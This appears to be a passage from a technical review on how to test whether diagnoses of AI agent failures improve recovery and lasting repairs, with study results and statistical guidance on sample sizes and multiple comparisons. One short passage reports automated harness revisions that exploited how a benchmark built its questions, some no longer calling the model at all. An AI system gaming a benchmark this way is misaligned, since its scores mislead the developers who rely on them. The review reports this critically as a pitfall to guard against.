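Explaining the cause made the largest difference for all three models. In the task with the lid, one Opus 5.5 agent knew only that the attempt had failed. It lowered a cube, stopped about two centimetres too high, decided that it had touched the wall of the box, and kept adjusting the cube's position. Another agent was told that a cube released over the box would stop on a lid. It tested the height with an empty gripper, pushed the lid off and put both cubes inside.

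Adding a verified repair lowered the recovery rate of both Claude models. Xie and colleagues concluded from the logs that agents given only the cause made their own plan and adjusted it as they went, whereas agents given a repair followed it mechanically even when an object had shifted slightly. They suggest that GPT-6 Astra benefited because its grasps were less precise and the repair contained concrete geometric guidance.

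This explanation is plausible, but the drops are too small to show a real effect. Opus 5.5 fell from 28 successes in 30 retries to 25, and Sonnet 5.5 from 22 in 36 to 21. Even if we treat all the retries as independent, a difference as large as Opus's would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Sonnet's successes with the hidden cause varied by two between repetitions, more than its drop of one. Across all three models, the repair did not change the total number of successes.

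The remedy may have added little because the cause already implied it. An agent told that there is a lid on the box hardly needs an instruction to remove it. In the shop, "the page was outdated" similarly implies looking for a newer one. No agent received the remedy without the cause, so the experiment can't show how well the remedy would have worked alone.

The explanations came from people who knew how the traps worked, so these results are an upper bound on how much an explanation can help and don't measure any diagnostic tool. They also show that the agents needed specific information. On tasks where the failure was hard to see, telling Opus 5.5 to verify every goal raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, while telling it the cause raised the rate to 88%.

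### Information the agent never had

A diagnosis can also raise success by passing on evidence that the agent could not get for itself. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in software repair in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*. They diagnosed faulty programs instead of failed agent runs and gave agents the diagnosis before their first attempt, but the same problem arises when an agent retries a task.

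Their program, FORECAST, runs tests that fail because of the bug and tests that pass. It records details such as which branches each run takes and how values compare, then lists the observations that distinguish the failing runs, in the order they occur. One entry might be that a condition on line 66 was false, and the next that the program called a function it never calls in passing runs. This list, called a cause chain, gives locations and an explanation but no remedy. Despite the name, it doesn't establish that one observation caused the next.

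Five agents attempted 300 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite. With the diagnosis, the share they resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9% when they used Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 31.2% to 56.1% when they used the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

The diagnoses came from the developers' own tests, which also determined whether a repair counted as a success. Three of the five agents never saw those tests, so some of their gain could come from learning what the tests checked.

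To control for access to the tests, Smytzek and colleagues included two agents, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, that could run the same tests with or without the diagnosis. With Haiku 4.5, RepairAgent resolved 268 bugs with the diagnosis and 133 without it, the largest gain of all, while AutoCodeRover resolved 210 and 179. Access to the tests therefore can't explain the whole effect. These agents could also fit their repairs to the tests, but when one of the researchers examined 50 of RepairAgent's successful repairs, 45 behaved like the developers' own fixes.

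Another control gave an agent the failing tests and their output in place of the diagnosis. It was one of several replacements that Smytzek and colleagues tried with Qwen3.5:

| Added to the bug report | Bugs resolved by mini-SWE-agent | Bugs resolved by RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mean of three runs) | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| Diagnosis of another bug in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| Locations from the diagnosis | 125 | 66 |
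| Failing tests and their output | 150 | not tested |
| Full diagnosis in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Full diagnosis (mean of three runs) | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| Full diagnosis, failing tests and their output | 234 | not tested |

Test output alone produced 40% of the full diagnosis's gain for mini-SWE-agent, which otherwise never saw the tests. Without this control, researchers would have credited the whole gain to the diagnostic method. The locations alone produced only 9% of the gain for mini-SWE-agent and 12% for RepairAgent, so most of the benefit came from the conditions and values observed at those locations.

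The diagnoses didn't simply contain the fix. Smytzek and colleagues found only four that stated either a condition on a line the real fix had edited or a value that appeared only in the fix, and none of the four described the new behaviour. The gain was also nearly as large when the diagnosis named none of the files that the fix had changed. With Haiku 4.5, it was 20.7 points in those cases, compared with 23.7 when the diagnosis named at least one.

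*ORACLE-SWE* (2026) measured how much several kinds of true information helped coding agents when each was supplied separately. A test that reproduced the bug helped most. The location of the edit ranked fourth of five on two benchmarks and second on another. When the experimenters checked for leaked test criteria that the agents could not have inferred, the test's contribution fell by only 4%. They attribute the rest to the test making the task's requirements precise, which is a legitimate benefit but is available to a developer only if such a test exists.

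### Wrong explanations

Giving an agent the diagnosis of another bug tests whether it benefits just from receiving something that looks like a diagnosis. This unrelated diagnosis neither helped nor did detectable harm. Smytzek and colleagues point out that a wrong diagnosis related to the actual failure might be worse, but they did not test one. An agent can easily dismiss a note about an unrelated part of the program, but a wrong diagnosis such as "the customer's order date was wrong" could send the shop's agent looking in the wrong place.

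Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately mismatched help in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*. They diagnosed the most common kind of failure across a whole benchmark and chose a recovery method to suit it. On AppWorld, where agents often lacked a procedure for working across several apps, they succeeded on 70.24% of tasks with the matched method, 64.88% with a mismatched one and 61.90% with a generic one. These percentages imply 168 tasks, so agents solved nine more with the matched method than with the mismatched one, a difference that could be due to chance. The mismatched method did at least as well as the generic one, which suggests that generic help is not always the stricter control and that including both would be safer.

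### The model that applies the fix

The same diagnosis can look useless or excellent depending on the agent that receives it. In the desktop experiment by Hu and colleagues, the location hint doubled the recovery rate of the three strongest agents, but the three weakest still recovered only 4.6% of the time, up from 1.8%. They rarely completed the tasks even from a clean start, so no hint could have helped them much. In the robot tasks, Sonnet 5.5 held an object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, which helps explain why Sonnet recovered less often when both were given the cause.

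A model can diagnose a failure correctly and still not find the right fix. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) examined cases where a language model had correctly identified both the faulty part of an online service and the type of fault. In those cases, 59% to 75% of the recovery actions it chose were invalid without retrieved reference material, and 40% to 62% were invalid with it. Similarly, the PROBE tool tested by Zhao and colleagues identified the cause of 65.4% of the failures, but the retries repaired only a third of that share.

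A capable agent can also succeed despite a poor diagnosis. In *SREGym* (2026), agents diagnosed and repaired faults in running cloud software. They repaired 68% to 89% of the faults after a correct diagnosis. After a wrong one, the rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower, but one agent still repaired 61.5%. Some agents recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause, while others saw that the problem persisted and tried another explanation. The difference in repair rates doesn't measure the effect of the diagnosis, because faults that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair.

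A stronger repairing model doesn't always benefit more from a diagnosis. The cause-chain study gave the same diagnoses to Haiku 4.5 and the weaker Qwen3.5. In Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, Haiku 4.5 gained 27.7 points and Qwen3.5 gained 8.3. In mini-SWE-agent, Haiku 4.5 gained 11.0 points and Qwen3.5 gained 25.0. Haiku 4.5 had less room to improve in mini-SWE-agent because it already resolved 56.0% of the bugs there without help, compared with 40.3% for Qwen3.5.

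A comparison of diagnostic tools should therefore use the same repairing agent for all of them, and preferably repeat the test with a second agent of different ability. If the tools rank differently with the two agents, a single ranking would be misleading. The shop's developers should give most weight to results with the agent they use, since an explanation that lets a stronger model find the right page may not be enough for theirs.

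## Lasting changes to the agent, tested on new tasks

A hint or a replaced action can fix only one run, so the online shop's developers have to change the agent itself to help the next customer. They could rewrite its standing instructions, remove outdated pages from its search tool, make it check a page's date before refusing a refund, or train the model further. The first three change the harness, which is the software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and control logic). A closed-loop test of any such change compares the old agent with the new one on tasks that weren't used to diagnose the failure or choose the fix.

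### Why repairing the diagnosed failures proves little

Suppose the developers tell the agent always to open the most recent page in its search results. The agent now completes the headphone refund and most of the other failed tasks they had studied. This is weak evidence that the agent has improved, because the developers based the instruction on those failures. The instruction may not help with new tasks, and it may cause regressions, meaning failures on tasks the agent used to solve. For example, the agent could fail when the most recent page is a draft of next year's policy.

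Choosing among many candidate fixes adds another bias. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 30 tasks, and the developers try 20 changes that have no effect. The best of the 20 will score about 76% on average, and the apparent gain of 16 points will vanish on new tasks.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models can improve agents' harnesses, found a pattern consistent with this. In 115 of 162 runs, the final version scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score during the search, though the paper notes that the two sets of tasks may also have differed in difficulty. In several runs of *EMHO* (2026), a similar system for agents that navigate and handle objects, success on the search tasks held steady or kept rising while success on held-out tasks levelled off or fell.

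Gains also tend to shrink as the new tasks become less like the old ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) revised an AI research agent's harness based on how the agent behaved on three tasks about making computer systems faster. The agent's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but did not clearly improve on unrelated ones.

### Dividing the tasks before the diagnosis

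The usual remedy is to split the tasks into three groups before anyone reads a failed run, as several systems do, including *ActiveSaddler* (2026).

| Group of tasks | What the shop's developers do with it |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Read the failed runs and write candidate fixes |
| Validation | Choose a candidate, rejecting any that breaks too many solved tasks |
| Final test | Compare the chosen version with the old agent |

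The validation and test groups have to include tasks the old agent solves, and the old and new agents both need several runs to distinguish regressions from bad luck.

Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can still give misleading results. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes revised harnesses with ready-made solutions that exploit how a benchmark constructs its questions. The most extreme ones no longer called the language model. Such a harness does just as well on held-out questions built in the same way. To guard against this, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks and also tests the result on five others.

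A new harness may also score higher just because it makes more model calls. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic harness revision with simple ways of using the same budget on the original agent. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, revision did no better than these alternatives, and its gains carried over poorly to held-out tasks. On two sets of games, revision beat the search baseline by 80% and 11%, but the system revised the harness separately for each task, so the result doesn't show that a revision helps on new tasks.

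### From failed steps to faulty software

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HarnessFix, which was built to turn diagnoses into lasting repairs. The paper's running example comes from AppWorld, where an agent had to request a payment. The agent read instructions that required the other person's email address but left the address out of its request. The request failed, but the harness reported success instead of the error, so the agent declared the task complete.

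HarnessFix handles such failures in six steps:

1. **Reconstruct the run.** A language model records what each step was for, whether it succeeded and what it changed. It then links steps that share information, such as the instructions and the incomplete request, and works out why the harness moved from one step to the next.
2. **Find the software responsible.** For each step and link, the model identifies the prompt, code, tool description or setting that produced the behaviour.
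3. **Diagnose the failure.** A second model works backwards from the end of the run, lists suspicious steps, and decides which ones were responsible and which part of the harness was at fault.
4. **Merge recurring diagnoses.** One failure may be an accident, so HarnessFix combines diagnoses from different runs when they involve the same part of the harness and the same cause.
5. **Write a limited repair.** A third model chooses from a list of repair types, which Chen and colleagues compiled from the development records of 30 open-source agents. A specification states which files it may change. In the payment example, the harness had to show the agent the error and require evidence of a payment request before accepting the task as complete.
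6. **Validate the repair.** HarnessFix runs the repaired agent on separate tasks. It accepts the repair only if the target fault becomes less common and the number of regressions stays within a limit. It also keeps a record of rejected repairs so that it doesn't propose them again.

The table gives success rates on the test tasks with GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs. The version without diagnosis wrote its repairs from summaries of the runs, and the version without validation skipped the acceptance checks on separate tasks.

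| Benchmark | Tasks (diagnosis / validation / test) | Original harness | Repaired without diagnosis | Repaired without validation | Full HarnessFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 60 / 30 / 60 | 43.3% | 51.1% | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 / 50 / 100 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 90 / 45 / 90 | 36.7% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34 / 17 / 34 | 17.6% | 21.6% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

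These percentages are based on 852 test runs in total. The fully repaired harnesses succeeded in 95 more runs than the original harnesses, while those repaired without diagnosis succeeded in only 38 more, a 60% smaller gain.

That is fairly good evidence that the diagnosis stage helps, but the reduced version also lacked the merged list of recurring faults. HarnessFix normally uses the diagnosed part of the harness to decide which types of repair to consider, so some of the drop could come from disrupting the later stages. A cleaner control would keep every stage and feed in diagnoses from unrelated runs.

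HarnessFix also did slightly better than Meta-Harness, which revises harness code using earlier versions, their scores and raw logs, without a separate diagnosis stage. HarnessFix succeeded in 27 more of the 852 runs, or about 3 percentage points, although Meta-Harness used 64% to 101% more tokens to find its revisions. The extra tokens evidently didn't make up for what HarnessFix gained from its diagnoses, its list of repair types or both.

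Skipping validation reduced the number of successes by 35. The regression check must have been weak on Terminal-Bench, where the original agent solved about 18% of tasks. A validation set of 17 tasks would contain only about three solved ones, leaving few that a bad repair could break. The paper doesn't report how many repairs passed or failed validation.

HarnessFix's diagnoses matched the human label for the responsible step in 85% of 80 failed runs, compared with 55% when the diagnosing model read the raw log. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that better diagnosis drives the gains, but they did not check whether repairs worked better when the diagnosis matched the human label.

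Part of the benefit was specific to the model. Repairs made for four other models raised their GAIA success by 14.5 to 17.7 points. When those models used the harness repaired for GPT-5 mini, they gained 5.5 to 9.5 points, between 31% and 61% of the gain from their own repairs. If the shop switched to another model, its developers would probably keep some of the benefit, but they would have to test the harness again.

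### Testing the diagnosis before the repair

HarnessFix does not test the diagnosis separately before the repair. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a test. Its experiments only repair models that answer questions about text, images and sound, but the procedure would suit an agent too.

EvalRx first writes the suspected cause as a hypothesis that a test could refute. It specifies the cases the hypothesis covers, the direction of the expected effect, the statistical test and the smallest effect that would count. For the shop, the hypothesis might be that the agent wrongly refuses refunds when an outdated page comes first, and that putting the current page first would raise success in those cases by at least 20 points. EvalRx freezes this wording before running the test, then labels the hypothesis supported, refuted or inconclusive.

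EvalRx promotes a repair only if the test supported its diagnosis, the repaired model beats the unchanged one on the target behaviour by a set margin, regressions elsewhere stay within a limit, and the repair is of an approved type. Retraining, for instance, needs a person's approval. EvalRx compares the two models on the same unseen cases. It also keeps the original model for later comparisons, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed.

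Liu and colleagues follow three repairs in detail:

| | Questions about charts | Sorting words | Questions about audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs screened | 9 | 15 | not given |
| Signs left after correction for multiple tests | 1 | 7 | not given |
| Hypotheses supported | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Accuracy before and after repair | 49.2% → 79.7% | 12.0% → 25.6% | 43.0% → 60.2% |
| Cases fixed | 45 | 22 | 30 |
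| Cases broken | 6 | 5 | 8 |

Five of the eight hypotheses survived, and each of the three repairs fixed more cases than it broke. There are no such counts for the rest of the study, so the overall survival rate is unknown. In the main experiments, accuracy rose in 30 of 36 combinations of model and task.

The audio repair worked even though EvalRx had refuted one of its three hypotheses and found the other two inconclusive. Liu and colleagues rightly describe it as an empirical repair with an unknown mechanism. The repair made the model check its answer before committing to it, which could help with many kinds of error. Even in the chart case, the diagnosis and the repair are only loosely connected. One supported hypothesis concerned calculation errors, but the repair had the model transcribe the chart and zoom in on it.

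Freezing the hypotheses gave only limited protection against chance patterns, because in these experiments EvalRx tested them on the same cases that had suggested them. A pattern that arose by chance could therefore still pass. Liu and colleagues explain that separate validation sets would have been too small. In pilot runs, testing on held-out cases had left few supported hypotheses to guide repairs.

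The repair results are sounder because the final comparison used unseen cases. The average gain may still be slightly too high, because a repair that fails the comparison leaves the old model in place and apparently counts as no change instead of a loss. EvalRx also had no control that searched for repairs on the same budget without a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

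### Repairs guided by a list of failure types

The best-known earlier attempt to turn diagnoses into design changes is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems by Cemri and colleagues. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 review, reports that human annotators studied five agent frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure, including ignored instructions, needless repetition and poor checking of results. Cemri and colleagues then changed the agents' roles and how they worked together, and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. The review adds that such changes were not enough on their own.

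At most, these gains show that the new designs were better than the old ones. Showing that the taxonomy helped would require a second group of developers to redesign the same systems after reading the same failures without it. Those developers might well have made roles clearer and improved coordination anyway, since both are standard advice. The number of tasks may also have been small, since three and five extra successes in 32 tasks would give gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points, to one decimal place.

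*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) used the taxonomy to guide an automated search that rewrote a simplified version of MetaGPT. Each new version scored 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of failures that a MAST-based annotator found. This score does not directly measure whether tasks were solved, and a system that attempted less could score higher because it had fewer chances to go wrong. A final test should therefore use a checker that inspects the finished work.

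### Redesign with the diagnosis removed

Two newer systems come closer to isolating the diagnosis. *EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) revises the harnesses of agents that carry out physical tasks in simulation or in text. It can change both the written instructions and the code that selects what the model sees.

For each decision, a diagnosing model checks whether the result of the previous action reached the agent and whether the agent responded sensibly. In the shop, it would check whether the policy page's date appeared in the agent's prompt. The fix is to change the code if the date was missing, or the instructions if the agent overlooked it.

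Feng and colleagues also ran the search without these diagnoses, giving the optimising model only the task descriptions and final outcomes. Both searches had the same number of optimisation passes. The results below are for VLABench, a set of robot-arm tasks. The new conditions included requests that needed common sense, instructions with more context, and unfamiliar surface textures.

| Harness | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
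|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| Revised without diagnosis | 62.1% | 41.6% |
| Revised with diagnosis, but without rules for organising the edits | 56.3% | 41.0% |
| Full EnactOpt | 63.8% | 55.7% |

The diagnosis added less than 2 points under familiar conditions but 14 under new ones, where the harness revised without it did worse than the original. A test that used only familiar tasks would have missed nearly all of the benefit. A possible explanation is that the optimising model, given only outcomes, makes changes that suit the training tasks, while a diagnosis directs it to a more general weakness.

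In the third row of the table, the optimising model had the diagnoses but no rules for organising its edits, and it made the agent worse, so any improvement shouldn't be credited to the diagnoses alone. Diagnosing every decision also takes extra model calls, so searches with the same number of passes can use different amounts of computation. Each row appears to come from a single search, and repeating it might produce a different harness.

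Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADIAS*, keep a list of recurring problems over ten rounds of revision. For each problem, the list records the evidence, the fixes already tried and whether the problem has returned. Without a diagnosis of the failures in each round, success changed as follows:

- on 32 customer-service tasks, it fell from 81.3% to 78.1%, a difference of one task;
- on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, it fell from 94.0% to 63.4%;
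- on 100 tasks in a crafting game, it fell from 91.0% to 76.0%.

The version without diagnosis also used fewer tokens for optimisation: 2.9 million compared with 8.1 million in customer service, and 4.5 million compared with 6.3 million in ALFWorld. But extra tokens did not guarantee success. A version that always built on the latest revision, whether or not that revision had helped, used 12.6 million tokens in ALFWorld and reached only 41.0%.

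As in EnactOpt, the results depended on how the diagnoses were used. One version of ADIAS kept the diagnostic reports but worked from a raw archive instead of the list of problems. It scored 60.4% in ALFWorld and 32.0% in the crafting game, lower than the version with no diagnoses. The useful reports may have been hard for the optimising model to find among the logs and old code.

Some of these differences could be due to luck in the search. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the whole optimisation three times in ALFWorld, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.3 points for the full system and 19.2 points for Meta-Harness. They apparently ran only one search for each reduced version of ADIAS, so it is unknown how much those results would vary.

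Neither study gave the optimising model diagnoses of unrelated failures for comparison, so we can't tell how much the content of the real diagnoses helped beyond general advice and extra computation.

### An A/B test at Meituan

*ATLAS* (2026) reports a test with real customers. Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services, has an AI assistant called Xiaotuan that searches for and recommends shops and deals. ATLAS checks the assistant's runs for dozens of faults, such as a search that doesn't match the request, an expired deal or a shop that doesn't exist. In one example, the assistant recommended the wrong kind of food. Its answer matched its search results, and ATLAS traced the error to an earlier step that had replaced the food category in the user's request.

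The paper describes acting on such diagnoses by changing the workflow or tools, collecting training data for weak areas, or using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. It has before-and-after results only for reinforcement learning. The developers trained the assistant on 10,000 requests and rewarded it for passing the ATLAS checks, with weights based on the diagnosed weaknesses and business priorities. A run that broke a safety or formatting rule received no reward.

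An assistant trained on these checks would probably do better on them, so the developers also had human annotators audit answers to 1,000 requests. The annotators did not know whether the old or the new version had written each answer. Both versions used the same underlying model, tools and harness. The share of answers with relevant recommendations rose by 6.2 percentage points, and the share with serious fabrications fell by 6.9 points.

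The new version then ran alongside the old one for 14 days in August 2026, with nearly two million users assigned to each:

| Measure | Relative change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers read to the end | +2.84% | +2.27% to +3.38% |
| Paid orders | +6.13% | +2.89% to +8.67% |
| Total value of paid orders | +4.51% | −1.41% to +10.43% |
| Sessions abandoned within five seconds | −1.29% | −1.45% to −1.19% |

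The test gives strong evidence that the new version changed what users did. It covered ordinary traffic, including requests the old version already handled well, so the results include the effect of any regressions. Paid orders are an imperfect measure of success, because an assistant can sell more without serving its users better. That is less likely here, because the human audit found that answers became more relevant and accurate.

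The experiment compares the newly trained assistant with the old one, so it can't separate the value of the diagnoses from the value of further training. To separate the two, Meituan would have needed a third version, trained on the same 10,000 requests with a single score for overall quality.

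## How many failures and repeated runs are needed

Meituan's A/B test could detect changes of a few percent because nearly two million users tried each version. Closed-loop tests often have fewer than 150 failed runs, and with so few, a difference of ten percentage points can easily be due to chance. What such a test can show depends on the number of failures, how often the agent reruns each one, and whether the failures are really separate cases.

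### One rerun with the diagnosis and one without

Suppose the online shop's developers have 50 failed refunds and rerun each one twice, once with a diagnosis and once with a placebo. The agent recovers in 12 cases with the diagnosis (24%) and in 7 with the placebo (14%).

| | Succeeds with the placebo | Fails with the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the diagnosis | 6 | 6 |
| Fails with the diagnosis | 1 | 37 |

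The 43 refunds with the same result in both conditions favour neither. The evidence comes from the other seven, six of which went the diagnosis's way. If the diagnosis had no effect, each of the seven would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often seven tosses would split six to one or more unevenly:

p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125

A worthless diagnosis would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, one time in eight, so 24% against 14% is not convincing. Even if every such case favors the diagnosis, at least six are needed to get a p-value below 0.05, since five out of five gives 0.06 and six out of six gives 0.03.

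*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the exact test because the usual approximation is unreliable when fewer than about 25 cases differ between conditions. On the shop's data, a normal approximation gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such approximations make error bars too narrow on small samples. If a fix repaired none of 20 failures, the normal approximation would give a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which they recommend for a single success rate, would run from 0% to 16%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian interval.

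McNemar's test uses only one yes-or-no result per condition for each failure. If the agent continues each failure several times, the developers can instead calculate the difference in success rates between the two conditions for each failure and average these differences. They can then randomly swap the two conditions within failures and see how often the average difference is at least as large. Canale and Soulis used this method to compare diagnosing models.

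### How many failures a ten-point gain requires

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. For two separate groups of failures, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates with and without the diagnosis. Detecting 30% against 20% takes about 290 failures per group, or 580 in total.

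Testing both conditions on the same failures requires fewer failures, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Suppose 15% of failures recover only with the diagnosis and 5% only with the placebo. The variance of the paired difference is then 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. Substituting 0.19 for the square brackets in the formula gives about 150 failures, each run once under each condition. With only 50 failures, the exact test would detect this ten-point gain about one time in four.

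Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving across 40 comparisons between language models. The unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala also warns that converting an unpaired sample size by hand can give half the number of questions needed. For example, to detect a difference between 65% and 60% when the two models' results have a correlation of 0.3, one shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

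Comparing two good diagnostic tools takes more failures than comparing one tool with a placebo, because the difference is usually smaller. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of failures needed. Canale and Soulis estimate that separating two of their leading models would take about 84 failures if the true difference were 10 points and 337 if it were 5.

### More failures or more repeats

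Repeating each continuation reduces the noise within a failure, but it can't make up for having tested too few failures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error for questions put to language models. Applied to a closed-loop test, the same reasoning gives

Var(average effect) ≈ [V + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / k] / N

Here N is the number of failures and k is the number of continuations per condition. V is the variance of the true effects, which is large if a diagnosis rescues some runs completely and does nothing for others.

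The table assumes recovery rates of 50% with the fix and 10% without it. It also assumes a V of 0.12, which means the true effects have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points.

| Failures | Continuations per condition | Total continuations | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 124 | ±16.9 points |
| 62 | 5 | 620 | ±10.8 |
| 62 | 10 | 1,240 | ±9.8 |
| 124 | 5 | 1,240 | ±7.6 |
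| 310 | 1 | 620 | ±7.6 |

With 62 failures and five continuations of each, doubling the number of continuations narrows the margin of error by only one point, while doubling the number of failures narrows it by more than three. Even unlimited continuations of the same 62 failures would leave a margin of ±8.6 points.

The formula assumes that the failures are independent and represent the cases the developers care about, and that continuations of the same failure are independent. It also slightly overstates the noise because it calculates p(1 − p) from average recovery rates. A fix that always works on half the failures and never on the rest has an average recovery rate of 50%, but its results don't vary between continuations of the same failure. If the placebo's recovery rate were 10% for every failure in the example, the margin for 62 failures and five continuations would be ±10.1 instead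 of ±10.8.

A single continuation per condition is the most efficient choice when new failures are free. But each new failure also has to be found, restored and diagnosed. The most efficient number of continuations is approximately

k = √(noise / V × price of a new failure / price of one more pair of continuations)

where the noise is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀), or 0.34 in the example. Five continuations are then about right if a new failure takes as many resources as nine pairs of continuations. More repeats are also worth buying when no more failures are available, or when the effect hardly varies between failures.

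When developers compare two versions of the same agent, the effect often varies little from task to task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared successive versions of two models in training on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that due to randomness in the answers. Rerunning existing tasks is then almost as useful as adding new ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that combining pairing and averaging reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

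A lasting change tested with one run per task can easily appear to help by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of 12 configurations. The best and worst of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing was changed between runs.

Lowering the temperature isn't a substitute for repeated runs. Miller advises against it because it changes the model being measured. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered one coding agent's temperature from 1 to 0, its success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, and its scores still varied from run to run.

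A claim about one particular failure needs many more repeats per failure than a claim about the average over many failures. With five continuations in each condition, five successes in one and one in the other give a p-value of 0.05, while four and one give 0.21. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates that detecting a model upgrade on one task takes about 21 runs of each version, and that distinguishing agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

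### Failures that are not independent

Three agents that fail the same task do not provide three independent failures, since a hint that suits the task may help all of them. The 536 failures in *Repair or Resample?* come from only 200 tasks, each attempted by three systems. The loss of information depends on how similar the results are within a task. The variance grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

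where m is the average number of failures per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With about 2.7 failures per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 536 failures would carry as much information as about 290 independent ones. The significance tests in that study avoid the problem, because they compare the repair methods separately within each system, where every task appears only once. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents act within their authority, likewise keeps its tests separate, noting that pooling the same scenarios across models would make the p-value too small.

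The outcomes of continuations from the same failure are also correlated. In the example with 62 failures, treating the 310 continuations in each condition as independent would understate the margin of error, giving ±6.5 points instead of ±10.8. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends averaging the runs of each task first, then calculating the error from those averages.

Different tasks can be related too, for example if they come from the same template or software project. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from different numbers of templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. The effect was weaker for SWE-bench, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

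Bootstrap resampling by task accounts for these connections. The experimenter randomly draws as many tasks as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps every run of each drawn task, and recalculates the difference between the fix and the control. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If tasks share templates or projects, the experimenter should resample whole templates or projects instead.

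Resampling whole groups, such as software projects, requires a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled projects in samples drawn from only two, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one project they never contained it. When there are too few projects, data from earlier evaluations can help by showing how much results usually vary between projects.

### Testing many diagnoses at once

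A study that compares many tools will probably find some "significant" differences even if all the tools are equally good. In 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%.

Holm correction controls the risk of false positives when making many comparisons. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. *GameEngineBench* (2026) made 55 comparisons between coding agents on 110 tasks. In one, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus solved 5 that Fable did not. The p-value was 0.003 before correction and 0.070 after, so the pair counts as a tie.

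The correction should cover every comparison the experimenters made, including those they leave out of the paper. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairs by default. Holm and the similar Bonferroni correction both remain valid when tests are related, although they can be stricter than necessary. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* is therefore mistaken when it argues against Bonferroni on the grounds that it assumes independent tests. A more lenient method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, suits exploratory studies. The memory study applied this method to 23 comparisons, four of which had p-values below 0.05. The strongest of the four was right at the method's threshold, and the other three narrowly missed it.

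Two tools may differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Canale and Soulis found no significant differences among 78 pairs of diagnosing models, but their intervals were about ±10 points, so the study could have missed differences that developers would care about. Kotawala likewise notes that an unresolved pair of models on a leaderboard may still differ in ability.

To show that two tools are practically equivalent, experimenters have to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Given the variation that Canale and Soulis measured between their leading models, an equivalence test would need about 370 failures to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the two models were exactly equal.

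### Comparing different numbers of attempts

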